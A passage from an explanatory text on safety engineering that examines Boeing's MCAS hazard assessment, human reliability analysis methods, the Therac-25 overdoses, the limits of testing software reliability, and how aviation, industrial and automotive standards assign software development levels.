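MCAS operated only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Two sensors, one on each side of the aircraft, measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a high reading from either one could trigger MCAS. MCAS then moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop MCAS permanently, they had to flip two cutout switches and adjust the stabiliser by hand, the standard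 procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser.

Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could at the wrong moment, and classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major hazard may reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload. Each class has its own limit on how often the failure may occur, so a higher class would have meant stricter design requirements.

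Boeing justified the classification to the NTSB by saying that pilots would readily notice the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier controls, and could return to level flight with the control column or the trim switches. If the nose-down movement continued, Boeing said, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed manufacturers to assume such responses. Boeing therefore did not need to estimate how often pilots would respond differently, and its classification in effect put that probability at zero.

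Boeing tested pilots' response to the hazard in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have. They wanted to study the pilots' reaction "regardless of underlying cause", so they did not simulate a false sensor reading. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator, but the hazard's classification stayed the same.

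### One sensor fault with several alarms

On both accident flights, a false reading from the sensor triggered MCAS. It also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Ethiopian crew also received a Master Caution alert. Boeing's simulator pilots had faced none of these warnings.

The same fault therefore caused the hazard and made it harder for the pilots to recognise. Because the pilots were the backup, assessing their response without the fault is much like assuming that two valves fail independently when a single cause can disable both.

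A third crew had faced the fault and survived. They flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight immediately before the accident.

| Flight | Left sensor's excess over the right | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | about 20° | Used the trim switches, then the cutout switches | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | about 20° | Used the trim switches against more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes | Crashed |
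| Ethiopian 302 | about 59° | Used the trim switches, then the cutout switches, which were apparently back on before impact | Crashed |

The captain of the first flight told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts after landing, but the aircraft flew again with the same fault.

The Lion Air 610 crew did much of what Boeing had assumed pilots would do. They used the trim switches against every nose-down movement, but they did not fully counter the last few or carry out the runaway stabiliser procedure. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses.

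### Calculating a human error probability

Boeing made an assumption about how pilots would respond, but nuclear risk analysts usually use human reliability analysis to estimate a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task in defined conditions. In aviation, however, a 2002 study by the FAA and the industry, cited by the NTSB, found no available method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

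SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is one of the simpler nuclear methods. The analyst starts with a base rate of 0.01 for a task that requires diagnosis, or 0.001 for one that requires only action. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, explain that the analyst then multiplies this rate by eight factors, including time, stress, procedures and the quality of the displays. A factor of 1 means conditions are normal.

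SPAR-H is meant for reactor operators, so applying it to pilots only illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose an analyst knows about the false reading and all the alarms it causes. The SPAR-H manual, which the NRC published in 2005, assigns a factor of 10 to barely adequate time, 5 to extreme stress and 50 to missing or misleading displays. Multiplying 0.01 by these gives 25, which cannot be a probability. When three or more factors make a task harder, the manual therefore prescribes a correction:

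P = (0.01 × 2,500) / (0.01 × 2,499 + 1) ≈ 0.96

A second analyst who had seen only Boeing's simulator test would get a different result. The pilots in that test had enough time and clear signs of the problem, so the analyst would adjust only for high stress, by a factor of 2. The result would be 0.02, about one forty-eighth of the first analyst's.

Both analysts have used the method correctly, for the same pilots and the same aircraft. Two of the three crews who met the fault lost their aircraft. If the chance of failure had been 0.02, two or more losses would occur in only about one in 850 sets of three flights. The second analyst's estimate of 0.02 was therefore almost certainly far too low, although three flights are too few to tell whether the true figure was nearer 0.5 or 0.96.

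To reach 0.96, the first analyst had to find out what else the sensor fed, and by then the danger would have been obvious without the calculation. As with the miswired Air Force panel, the arithmetic is more useful to someone who only suspects a problem. An analyst who thought there was a 10% chance that the displays would mislead the pilots in this way would get 0.1 × 0.96 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.11. That is nearly six times the 0.02 they would get by ignoring the possibility, which is a good reason to check the displays.

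### Whether "error" is a cause or a label

Against such calculations, Leveson argues that people act on their process models, so an analyst should ask what the pilots believed and why. On these flights, both the software and the pilots received poor information. MCAS acted on a false reading that the nose was far too high. The pilots faced a stall warning from the control column, conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, and a nose that kept dropping. No alert identified a single sensor as the cause. The captain who landed safely worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser.

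Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown the 737 for an airline, argues that investigators often label an action an "error" after they know how it ended. He thinks they should instead work out why the action made sense at the time. The cutout switches on the MAX are a good example. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight moved them to "cutout" and then back to "normal". The problem returned almost immediately, so he switched the system off again. Someone on the Ethiopian flight apparently also turned the switches back on, about half a minute before impact. MCAS acted again and the aircraft dived, leaving the crew no time to undo the decision.

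Dekker and Leveson also note that skilled workers routinely adapt procedures, because the people who write them cannot foresee every situation. Nobody objects until there is an accident, and investigators then call the adaptation a violation. On this view, departing from a procedure is a poor definition of error. The NTSB's recommendations dealt with the gap between the assumptions and what the crews experienced. When the board issued them, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that they were not an analysis of what the pilots had done.

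Correct beliefs would not always have been enough. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had Boeing's flight manual revised to describe the effects of a false reading and to tell pilots to leave the switches in "cutout". The Ethiopian crew discussed and used the switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. An analysis of the pilots' beliefs also needs to cover what they could physically do, including whether they had the strength and time to recover.

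The argument about labels is also compatible with measurement. An experimenter can set a time limit for a task before a test, then count how many crews meet it. This measures how a design and its users perform together, without blaming anyone. But the result applies only to the test conditions and is not a general property of pilots or reactor operators.

### Reactor crews in a simulator

Organisations from ten countries ran such an experiment in Halden, Norway, and described it in NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). Fourteen licensed crews operated a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions, mostly using different methods. The crews did not know in advance what would happen, and the Halden staff analysed their performance without seeing the predictions.

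The organisers used two kinds of accident, each in an easy and a hard version. One was a leak in a steam generator, where water from the reactor heats a separate supply of water to make steam. The other was a loss of the water that refills the steam generators. The analysts made predictions for 15 tasks, and the crews' results on five of them were:

| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Isolate the leaking steam generator in time, easy version | 1 of 14 |
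| The same task with a broken steam line and no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the generators run dry, easy version | 0 of 10 |
| The same task with two of three water-level gauges wrong | 7 of 10 |
| Notice a leaking relief valve within five minutes of closing it | 7 of 7 |

The faulty gauges created a problem similar to the one on the MAX. The procedure told crews to start emergency cooling when the level in two generators fell below 12%, but two of the three gauges were stuck above that level, so the gauges would never show this condition. The procedure also directed the crews to restore the water supply by another route, which took up most of their attention. In one late crew, the operators suspected the gauges, but their supervisor disagreed.

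It is also doubtful whether the three crews who succeeded should count as successes. Only one worked out that the gauges were wrong, and an expert still rated it poorly for waiting too long afterwards. The other two had accidentally raised the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit, which met a second condition for starting emergency cooling. One of them raised it by starting a safety system when the procedure did not call for it, and the expert rated that crew well. This supports Dekker's point that outcomes are a poor guide to performance.

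The NRC study also supports Leveson's view of procedures. It found that the emergency procedures did not cover these situations in enough detail and often left operators to make their own judgements. Many analysts had assumed the procedures would keep the crews on nearly the same path.

All the crews that failed at the relief valve task had closed the valve and moved on to the next steps. They were unlikely to look beyond the valve's indicator in the time allowed, much like the operators of the Air Force system and those at Three Mile Island. One team of analysts gave this failure a probability of only 0.025. If that had been right, the chance of all seven crews failing would have been about six in a trillion. The team had assumed that the crews would not need to diagnose anything further once they were following the right procedure.

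### How the predictions compared

After the organisers set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the rest typically differed by a factor of about 100 for the leaking steam generator and about 10 for the loss of water. The ammonia-store teams still disagreed by similar factors on most accidents after they had shared the same basic inputs. At least in these exercises, predictions of human error varied no more than predictions of failures in pipes and loading arms.

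No method was consistently high or low, so a regulator could not choose one for being cautious. Taken together, the predictions correctly rated the hard version of the water-loss accident as more difficult than the easy one, and most put the chance of failing with the faulty gauges above 0.1. But many were too low for the hardest tasks, where an analyst most needs a warning. Some teams had left out the thinking that the crews would have to do, while others had identified the right difficulties but had not raised their probabilities to match.

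The analysts were too pessimistic about recovery. Many methods assume that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again, but all seven crews that missed the first deadline for emergency cooling started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Once the generators were dry, the readings flattened out at different levels, which made the faulty gauges easier to spot. These crews benefited from more time and better information, whereas a 737 crew had less room to recover after each new nose-down movement.

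An experiment with only 14 crews, like a short accident record, could provide little information about small probabilities. If no crew fails in 14 attempts, the true chance of failure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13.

A more important limit on the comparison with MCAS is that the organisers gave the analysts detailed descriptions of the scenarios, including the missing or false readings. The experiment therefore tested whether analysts could predict behaviour in known conditions. Boeing's assessment went wrong at an earlier stage, when nobody included the false reading and its alarms in the pilots' test.

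### Methods that model the context

In some methods, analysts start with the situation and consider how it could lead a competent crew to act wrongly. For the Halden tasks, analysts using two of these methods, ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) and the French method MERMOS, wrote stories about how a crew might fail. The NRC study found that these stories often resembled what the crews did, which is good evidence that analysts can anticipate more than a generic slip. However, a better story did not necessarily improve the probability estimate, because analysts still had to use judgement to derive the estimate from the story.

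CREAM (the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), developed by Erik Hollnagel, whose later ideas about safety Leveson disputes, separates observation, interpretation, planning and execution. The CREAM team at Halden used the same three types of failure for every task: late interpretation, wrong planning and late action. These described the crews' problems fairly well, but the resulting probabilities were too similar to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Of the method's 116 multipliers for working conditions, 62 equal 1, so a bad condition can leave the estimated error probability unchanged.

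A different weakness of SPAR-H is that its manual does not make clear whether following a procedure counts as diagnosis or action, and this choice alone changes the base rate tenfold. Boring and Blackman call the method reliable and easy to use. The NRC study agreed that it was easy to use, but warned that this could hide the need to study the task carefully.

The NRC wanted to know how much of the disagreement came from the methods and how much from the people using them. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) therefore had several teams apply each of four methods or combinations of methods, including SPAR-H and ATHEANA, to the same tasks. They compared the teams' analyses with the performance of crews in an American plant's simulator. The three scenarios were a loss of feedwater followed by a leaking steam generator, a loss of cooling to the reactor's pumps,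 and a leaking steam generator on its own. Unlike the teams in the earlier study, these teams could visit the plant and interview its staff.

The findings largely agreed with the first study's. After visiting the plant, teams using the same method still had to rely on judgement and reached different results, partly because they estimated the required time differently, chose different factors to represent the same difficulty, or formed different impressions from interviews.

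The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, had already begun work on IDHEAS (the Integrated Decision-tree Human Event Analysis System) to reduce this variation. NRC staff later developed a broader framework, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021) set out in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*. Analysts using it consider whether people detect the relevant information, understand it, choose a response, carry it out and coordinate with other teams. A version for assessing particular events and plant conditions followed in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022). Applied to MCAS, the method would lead an analyst to examine the pilots' conflicting information, but the analyst would still have to know that one sensor could produce it. The Halden experiment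 did not test either version because it predated both.

### Questions for MCAS before certification

The following is the author's reconstruction of how each approach could have examined MCAS before certification. It benefits from knowledge of both crashes.

An STPA team would have drawn MCAS and the pilots as two controllers of the same stabiliser. It would then have looked for commands that could be unsafe:

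- MCAS moves the nose down when the nose is not too high.
- MCAS moves the nose down again after the pilots have reversed the first movement.
- The pilots do not use the cutout switches, or turn them back on while the sensor reading is still high.

For the first command, the team would have asked what could give MCAS a wrong process model, and a false sensor reading is an obvious answer. For the third, it would have asked what the pilots would see and feel at that moment. Considering the two questions together would have led the team to the combined alarms. The team could then have required MCAS to compare both sensors, limited how often MCAS could act, and asked for an alert that identified the faulty sensor.

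Methods other than STPA could also have identified the sensor problem. The NTSB notes that ordinary safety assessments can include failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers who thoroughly traced the effects of a false sensor reading could have found both MCAS and the alarms. STPA's advantage is that it puts the pilots and their information in the same model as the software, so the team is less likely to study them separately. A team using STPA could still have gone wrong by accepting Boeing's belief that pilots would recognise the problem from the trim wheel.

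A PRA team would have started by asking how often the false reading happens. Suppose it happened once in a million flights. If pilots failed to recover 2% of the time, the aircraft would crash once in 50 million flights. If they failed half the time, it would crash once in two million. This 25-fold difference would have shown how much the crash rate depended on the pilots, and a good analyst would have tried to find out which failure rate was closer to the truth.

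The team could also have compared possible fixes. If MCAS acts only when both sensors read high, and 10% of false readings affect both sensors, false activations fall by a factor of ten. The crash rate falls by the same factor, whether pilots fail 2% or 50% of the time. However, MCAS would not work when the sensors disagreed. Extra training might help as much, but its value would depend on the human error probability, the least certain number in the calculation. Boeing developed a software update with additional protection after the Lion Air accident.

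A better simulator test would have helped both teams. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly, and that the FAA develop methods for checking such assumptions. Boeing could have tested MCAS by feeding a false reading into the simulator and watching crews who didn't expect it. A test with five crews would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one failure if crews failed half the time, but only about a 5% chance if they failed one time in a hundred, so five successes would not have shown that the design was safe.

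## Software in safety standards

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold to cancer clinics in the 1980s. It treated patients with electrons or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a target. In a March 1983 fault tree for the machine, AECL's analysts gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" 4 in a billion.

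Clinics installed only eleven Therac-25 machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died from the effects. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL gave no justification for either probability. Its analysts assumed that testing had reduced the programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. The two figures apparently covered only hardware faults in the computer and random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

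### Two programming errors

Two of the overdoses happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. Each time, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake, and moved the cursor back to change it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed most changes the operator made during that time. If she finished editing within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings, which used a current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment. The first patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested the dose was 16,500 to 25,000.

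Only a fast typist could trigger this error, so it became more likely as operators gained experience. The clinic's physicist had to practise before he could reproduce it.

A different error caused an overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software added one to a counter each time it ran a set-up routine, and it skipped the check on the turntable's position whenever the counter was zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" at one of those moments, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended 86.

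Both errors were systematic failures, since every machine ran the same program. But they still occurred at a rate, because the timing of an operator's keystrokes was partly a matter of chance. If the machines gave 200,000 treatments in all, and AECL's 4 in a billion was the chance of a wrong mode in each one, the chance of two or more such events would have been about one in three million. The estimate was almost certainly too low by a very large factor.

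AECL's older Therac-20 had the same editing error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the error blew fuses several times a week whenever new students were learning to use the machine. Nobody was hurt, because separate circuits stopped the beam from coming on. AECL had left such circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

The accidents also provide direct evidence for Leveson's worry that low numbers make people overconfident. After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a switch, although its engineers could not make the switch fail. It modified the machines and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". That December, a patient at Yakima developed striped burns after treatment. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned, given such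 an improvement in safety. AECL had also told them that it knew of no similar injuries, so the number was only part of the reason for their disbelief.

AECL's later analysts used a far higher figure. According to the sidebar *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, they gave every software event the same failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, citing the machine's past performance. Leveson and Turner object that this is like assigning one failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code, who could not establish high confidence in the functions that spread the beam and chose its energy. AECL therefore added interlocks for both functions that worked without the computer.

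### How long a test would take

AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant "2,700 hours of use". Even without a failure, that many hours would have supported only a modest claim about the software's reliability.

If a program fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A tester who has seen no failures in T hours can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/T. After 2,700 hours without a failure, the limit is about one failure per 900 hours.

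| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12 days |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The last row matters because one in a billion is the target for the worst failures in civil aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, uses this kind of calculation to argue that nobody can demonstrate such rates by testing. They accept that software errors can have a rate, because a program's inputs arrive in a partly random order, but they argue that the rate is too low to measure.

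Fixing errors as they appear does not solve the problem, because each error is rarer than the one before and takes longer to appear in testing. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which removing errors reduced a program's chance of failure from 0.98 to less than 0.001 per input. They extended the trends for six such programs to a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours. Finding the last error that must be removed to reach that level would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

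Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in the same year, partly by a Bayesian argument. If a tester starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, its chance of running for another s hours is about t/(t + s), so it has about an even chance of running for another t hours. After a year without failure, its chance of running for another billion hours would be about 1 in 114,000. A tester who wants to claim higher reliability needs evidence beyond the test.

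Testing is more practical for modest reliability targets, especially when the software seldom has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run ten inputs a second, testing to even their one-in-a-billion target takes only 1.3 years. They warn that slow systems usually need more time to process each input, and that someone must also check the answers.

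The computer that opens the pressure vessel's relief valves has to act about once every ten years. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 overpressures, engineers would have to simulate 3,000 overpressures without a failure, which would take three weeks at ten minutes each. The simulations would also have to resemble real overpressures, but engineers who did not know about the fast reaction would not include it.

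### Programs written by separate teams

If one program cannot be shown to be reliable enough, an engineer might run three, written by separate teams, and use the majority answer. Suppose each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If they fail independently, at least two will be wrong in the same run about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run a second, the system would fail about once in 93 million hours. On that assumption, engineers could test each program to a modest target and calculate the system's much lower failure rate from the results.

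Like multiplying the failure rates of two relief valves, this calculation assumes that failures are independent. If 1% of each program's errors are common to all three, the system fails about once in 28,000 hours, more than 3,000 times the calculated rate.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They collected 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, probably because people who write programs from the same specification find the same parts difficult.

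Some researchers disputed the experiment, but others found similar results. Even so, a second version can still catch many of the first one's errors, though an engineer cannot work out how many by multiplying the failure rates. Testing cannot settle the question for very reliable systems either. If the versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure.

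### Development levels in place of failure rates

Regulators still have to decide whether an aircraft or a chemical plant may use software. They usually set numeric targets for hardware and specify how carefully developers must work on software.

In civil aviation, the numbers apply to failure conditions, such as "the pilots lose all control of the elevators". Guidance for large aircraft limits each catastrophic condition to about one in a billion flight hours. This limit was derived from a historical rate of about one serious accident in a million hours. A tenth of those accidents were attributed to aircraft systems, and that tenth was divided among an assumed 100 catastrophic conditions per aircraft. The target is therefore a rough allocation, made before anyone asked whether software could be shown to meet it.

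Engineers calculate whether the hardware meets the limit. For the software, they use DO-178C, a standard the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011. It sets the software's development level according to the worst failure condition the software could contribute to.

| Worst failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
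| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 (guide only) | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 |

Higher levels also require more thorough testing and more independent checking. Suppose a program contains the rule "open the vent if the pressure is high and nobody is standing beside it". At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of each decision, so the vent opens in one test and stays shut in another. At level A, they must show that the pressure and the person's presence can each change the outcome on its own.

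IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, used in the chemical industry and many others. Its second edition dates from 2010. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a numeric band.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour, if in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
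| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers calculate whether random hardware failures stay within the band. The vessel's two relief valves reach level 3 if they fail independently, but only level 2 if 10% of their failures have a common cause (the beta factor).

The standard prescribes techniques to guard against systematic failures, which include all software errors. Its tables give each technique a grade at each level, such as "recommended" or "highly recommended". Writing software requirements with formal methods, which express them in mathematics, is recommended at level 3 and highly recommended at level 4. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique must justify the decision.

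### From a braking hazard to a list of activities

ISO 26262 applies the same division to cars. Its first edition appeared in 2011 and its second in 2018. Automatic emergency braking, for example, stops the car when its sensors detect an obstacle. One hazard is that the car brakes hard on a motorway with nothing ahead, and the car behind hits it. The ratings below are illustrative.

1. **Rate the hazard.** The crash could kill, so its severity gets the top rating. People spend more than a tenth of their driving time on motorways, so exposure does too. The team thinks that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid harm, which gives the top rating for lack of controllability. Three top ratings produce level D, the strictest of the standard's four automotive safety integrity levels. Lowering any one rating by a step reduces this to level C.
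2. **Set a safety goal.** The car must not brake hard unless there is an obstacle. This is much like a safety constraint in STAMP, and it carries the level D rating with it.
3. **Check the hardware.** Random failures may violate the goal less than once in 100 million hours. The design must also prevent or control about 99% of the faults that could violate it by themselves.
4. **Develop the software.** This has no failure rate to meet. At level D the standard highly recommends the same kind of test coverage as aviation's level A, along with inspections of the code and other checks. People outside the developers' line of management must assess the result.

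The team also has to examine the signals between the car's computers. *What is System Safety?* describes a brake controller that tells a wheel's suspension to stiffen while the car is cornering. It lists ways this could go wrong, such as the network losing or corrupting the message or delivering it in the wrong time slot, or the wrong component acting on it.

The first step uses likelihood, but only in broad classes. Controllability is a crude estimate of the probability of human error, and it has the same weakness as Boeing's assessment of MCAS. If the team is too optimistic about how drivers will respond, it will set the level too low, and everyone will take less care afterwards. But engineers can also use the rating to find a better remedy than extra care. If they limit how hard or how long the system can brake without the driver, most following drivers could avoid a collision, which makes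 the hazard itself less serious.

The car can also brake needlessly when every part works. Its radar might detect a metal sign above the road, and the software might classify the sign as a stopped vehicle, exactly as its designers specified. ISO 26262 does not cover this case because no part has failed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that come from the limits of a function or from foreseeable misuse. Developers search for situations in which the function behaves dangerously, then improve it or restrict where it can operate. They must also look for dangerous situations they don't yet know about, partly through road tests. An annex shows how STPA can help with the search.

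Some of these hazards are common enough to measure. If the manufacturer will accept one false hard stop in 10 million kilometres, it must test for 30 million kilometres without one to be 95% confident of meeting the target. A hundred test cars could do this by driving 300,000 kilometres each. The roads would have to be typical of those customers use, and a major change to the software would restart the count.

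### Requirements that rigour does not correct

Leveson doubts that extra care in development makes software much safer. In her 2019 article, she writes that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, often incomplete ones, and that rigorous development does not affect whether requirements are complete. Even the most thorough test of a program shows only that it meets its requirements.

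MCAS fits her argument because level A tests would have confirmed that it responded to a high sensor reading as Boeing intended. The Navy's missile software would presumably have passed them too.

Her "almost all" is harder to check. The British booklet on 34 control system failures, which Crawford cited against PRA, gave the specification as the main cause in 15 cases, fewer than half. Changes after the system entered service accounted for seven, design and implementation for five, operation and maintenance for five, and installation for two. The failures involved control systems in general and were not a random sample.

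Accident counts also leave out the errors that developers caught. If rigorous work removes most coding errors, the remaining accidents will come mainly from requirements, and rigour will look useless even though it is working. The Therac-25 shows what can happen without rigour. One person wrote the software over several years, with very little documentation, and AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that no single test plan existed. Leveson and Turner call the case unusual because it involved coding errors, and they regard good software engineering as a necessary minimum. A developer following any of these standards would have had to test the parts of the program separately and review the code, and would have been much more likely to find the counter that returned to zero.

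The hazard rating also affects the design of the system, not just its code. Aviation rules forbid designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophic condition. If Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS rely on one sensor. An STPA team that questioned Boeing's assumption about pilots could have raised the rating, and the ordinary standards would then have required a different design.

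Nobody can show experimentally, either, how much each level reduces the risk when the target is very low. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can compare development methods only for software of low or moderate reliability. For the most critical software, the choice of method depends on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. There are good reasons to expect more errors in untested code, so the choice is not arbitrary, but nobody has measured how many accidents the step from level B to level A prevents.

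### Treating a level as a failure rate

Other critics object to printing numeric bands beside software levels. An engineer drawing a fault tree needs a value for "software fails". If the software has met the requirements for integrity level 3, the engineer enters the rate listed for that level, which is below one failure in 10 million hours. But using the prescribed techniques does not show that the software will achieve that rate.

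DO-178C warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that analysts cannot use levels as they would use hardware failure rates. Ladkin (2005) goes further and recommends giving up claims of extremely low dangerous-failure rates, because nobody can demonstrate them. Some nuclear analysts nevertheless assign numbers to safety software, and analysts would be tempted to do the same with integrity levels for AI.

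Leaving the software out of the total can be just as misleading. Suppose the emergency braking hardware causes one false stop per 100 million hours, as level D requires, and an unnoticed software flaw causes one per 100,000 hours. The hardware then accounts for about a thousandth of the false stops. A manager who sees only the hardware figure is falsely reassured, as the readers of AECL's fault tree were.

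Refusing to quantify the reliability of any software would also waste information. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it. He warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible. Engineers could easily run three weeks of simulated overpressures on the vessel's computer, and a single failure would give them more information than another document about how the team had worked.

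### Evidence from years of service

A large fleet can provide far more operating hours than any test. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 flown by Qantas pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. One of its computers had sent bursts of false readings of the angle between the wing and the air, and the flight control software mishandled a particular pattern of them. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau knew of no other such case in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. One event in that time suggests a rate between about one in 5 million and one in a billion hours. No laboratory test could have produced such evidence, but it became available only after people had been injured.

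Suppliers can use service records as evidence for software they want to reuse. For a function in continuous use, the highest failure rate in the level 3 band is one failure in 10 million hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes 30 million failure-free hours, which an operating system running on 10,000 machines would accumulate in about four months.

But the hours count only if the new use resembles the old one, and the Therac machines show how easily the two can differ. The Therac-20 software had run in clinics for years without hurting anyone, because the hardware hid its errors. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. During that time the operator learned to type faster, so the same software was being used under different conditions.

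Someone also has to notice and report the failures. Leveson and Turner cite a US government finding that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. If only 1% of failures reach the supplier, T hours without a reported failure bound the failure rate at 300/T instead of 3/T. The supplier of the operating system would then need 3 billion such hours instead of 30 million.

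Bayesian methods can combine a service record with confidence from careful development. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before the software enters service, that it contains no dangerous fault, and it then runs for a million hours without a dangerous failure. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown itself by now, and one that causes very rare failures adds little risk. The worst case is a fault in between, which causes about one failure in a million hours. Even allowing for such a fault, the chance of failure in the next hour is at most about one in 25 million. An assessor with no prior opinion would put it at about one in a million.

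This argument defends development levels better than the numeric bands do. Rigorous work can make someone more confident that a particular fault is absent, but it cannot show that software fails only once in 100 million hours. The 90% figure is still a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. If the assessor were only 50% confident, the limit would be about one failure in 3.6 million hours.

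Littlewood and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, applied a similar idea in 2012 to two programs that protect the same plant. One is complex, and tests show that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000. The other is so simple that an assessor is 99% confident it has no faults. The system fails only if the first program fails and the second has a fault, so the chance is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 demands. Multiplying is easier to justify here than for two programs that both fail occasionally, because whether the simple program has a fault doesn't depend on which demand makes the complex one fail. But the assessor's doubts about the two programs may be related, in which case multiplying the two estimates could understate the risk.

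The 99% must also account for possible errors in the requirements. If the designers of the vessel's control program chose its pressure limit without knowing about the fast reaction, the valves could open too late even though the code applied that limit correctly. An assessor who had read only the code would have no reason to lower the 99%.

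## The Black Hawk helicopter and Leveson's substitute for likelihood

In 2012 the manufacturer Sikorsky issued a safety assessment of the UH-60MU, an upgraded Black Hawk army helicopter in which computers pass the pilots' commands to the rotors. Leveson reports in her 2019 article that the assessors rated the loss of the flight information displayed in the cockpit as catastrophic but improbable. They considered only two safeguards, redundant hardware and a high level of rigour in developing the software.

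Leveson objects that redundancy doesn't prevent design errors and that rigour doesn't correct flawed requirements. Her own evidence comes from an STPA of the same helicopter.

### What STPA added to the official assessment

Abrecht, Arterburn, Leveson and three colleagues (2016) describe that analysis in *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*. They studied only the cockpit warnings connected with the electrical and flight control systems, and identified 126 unsafe control actions. They report that STPA found every hazard Sikorsky had listed for those two systems, and many others.

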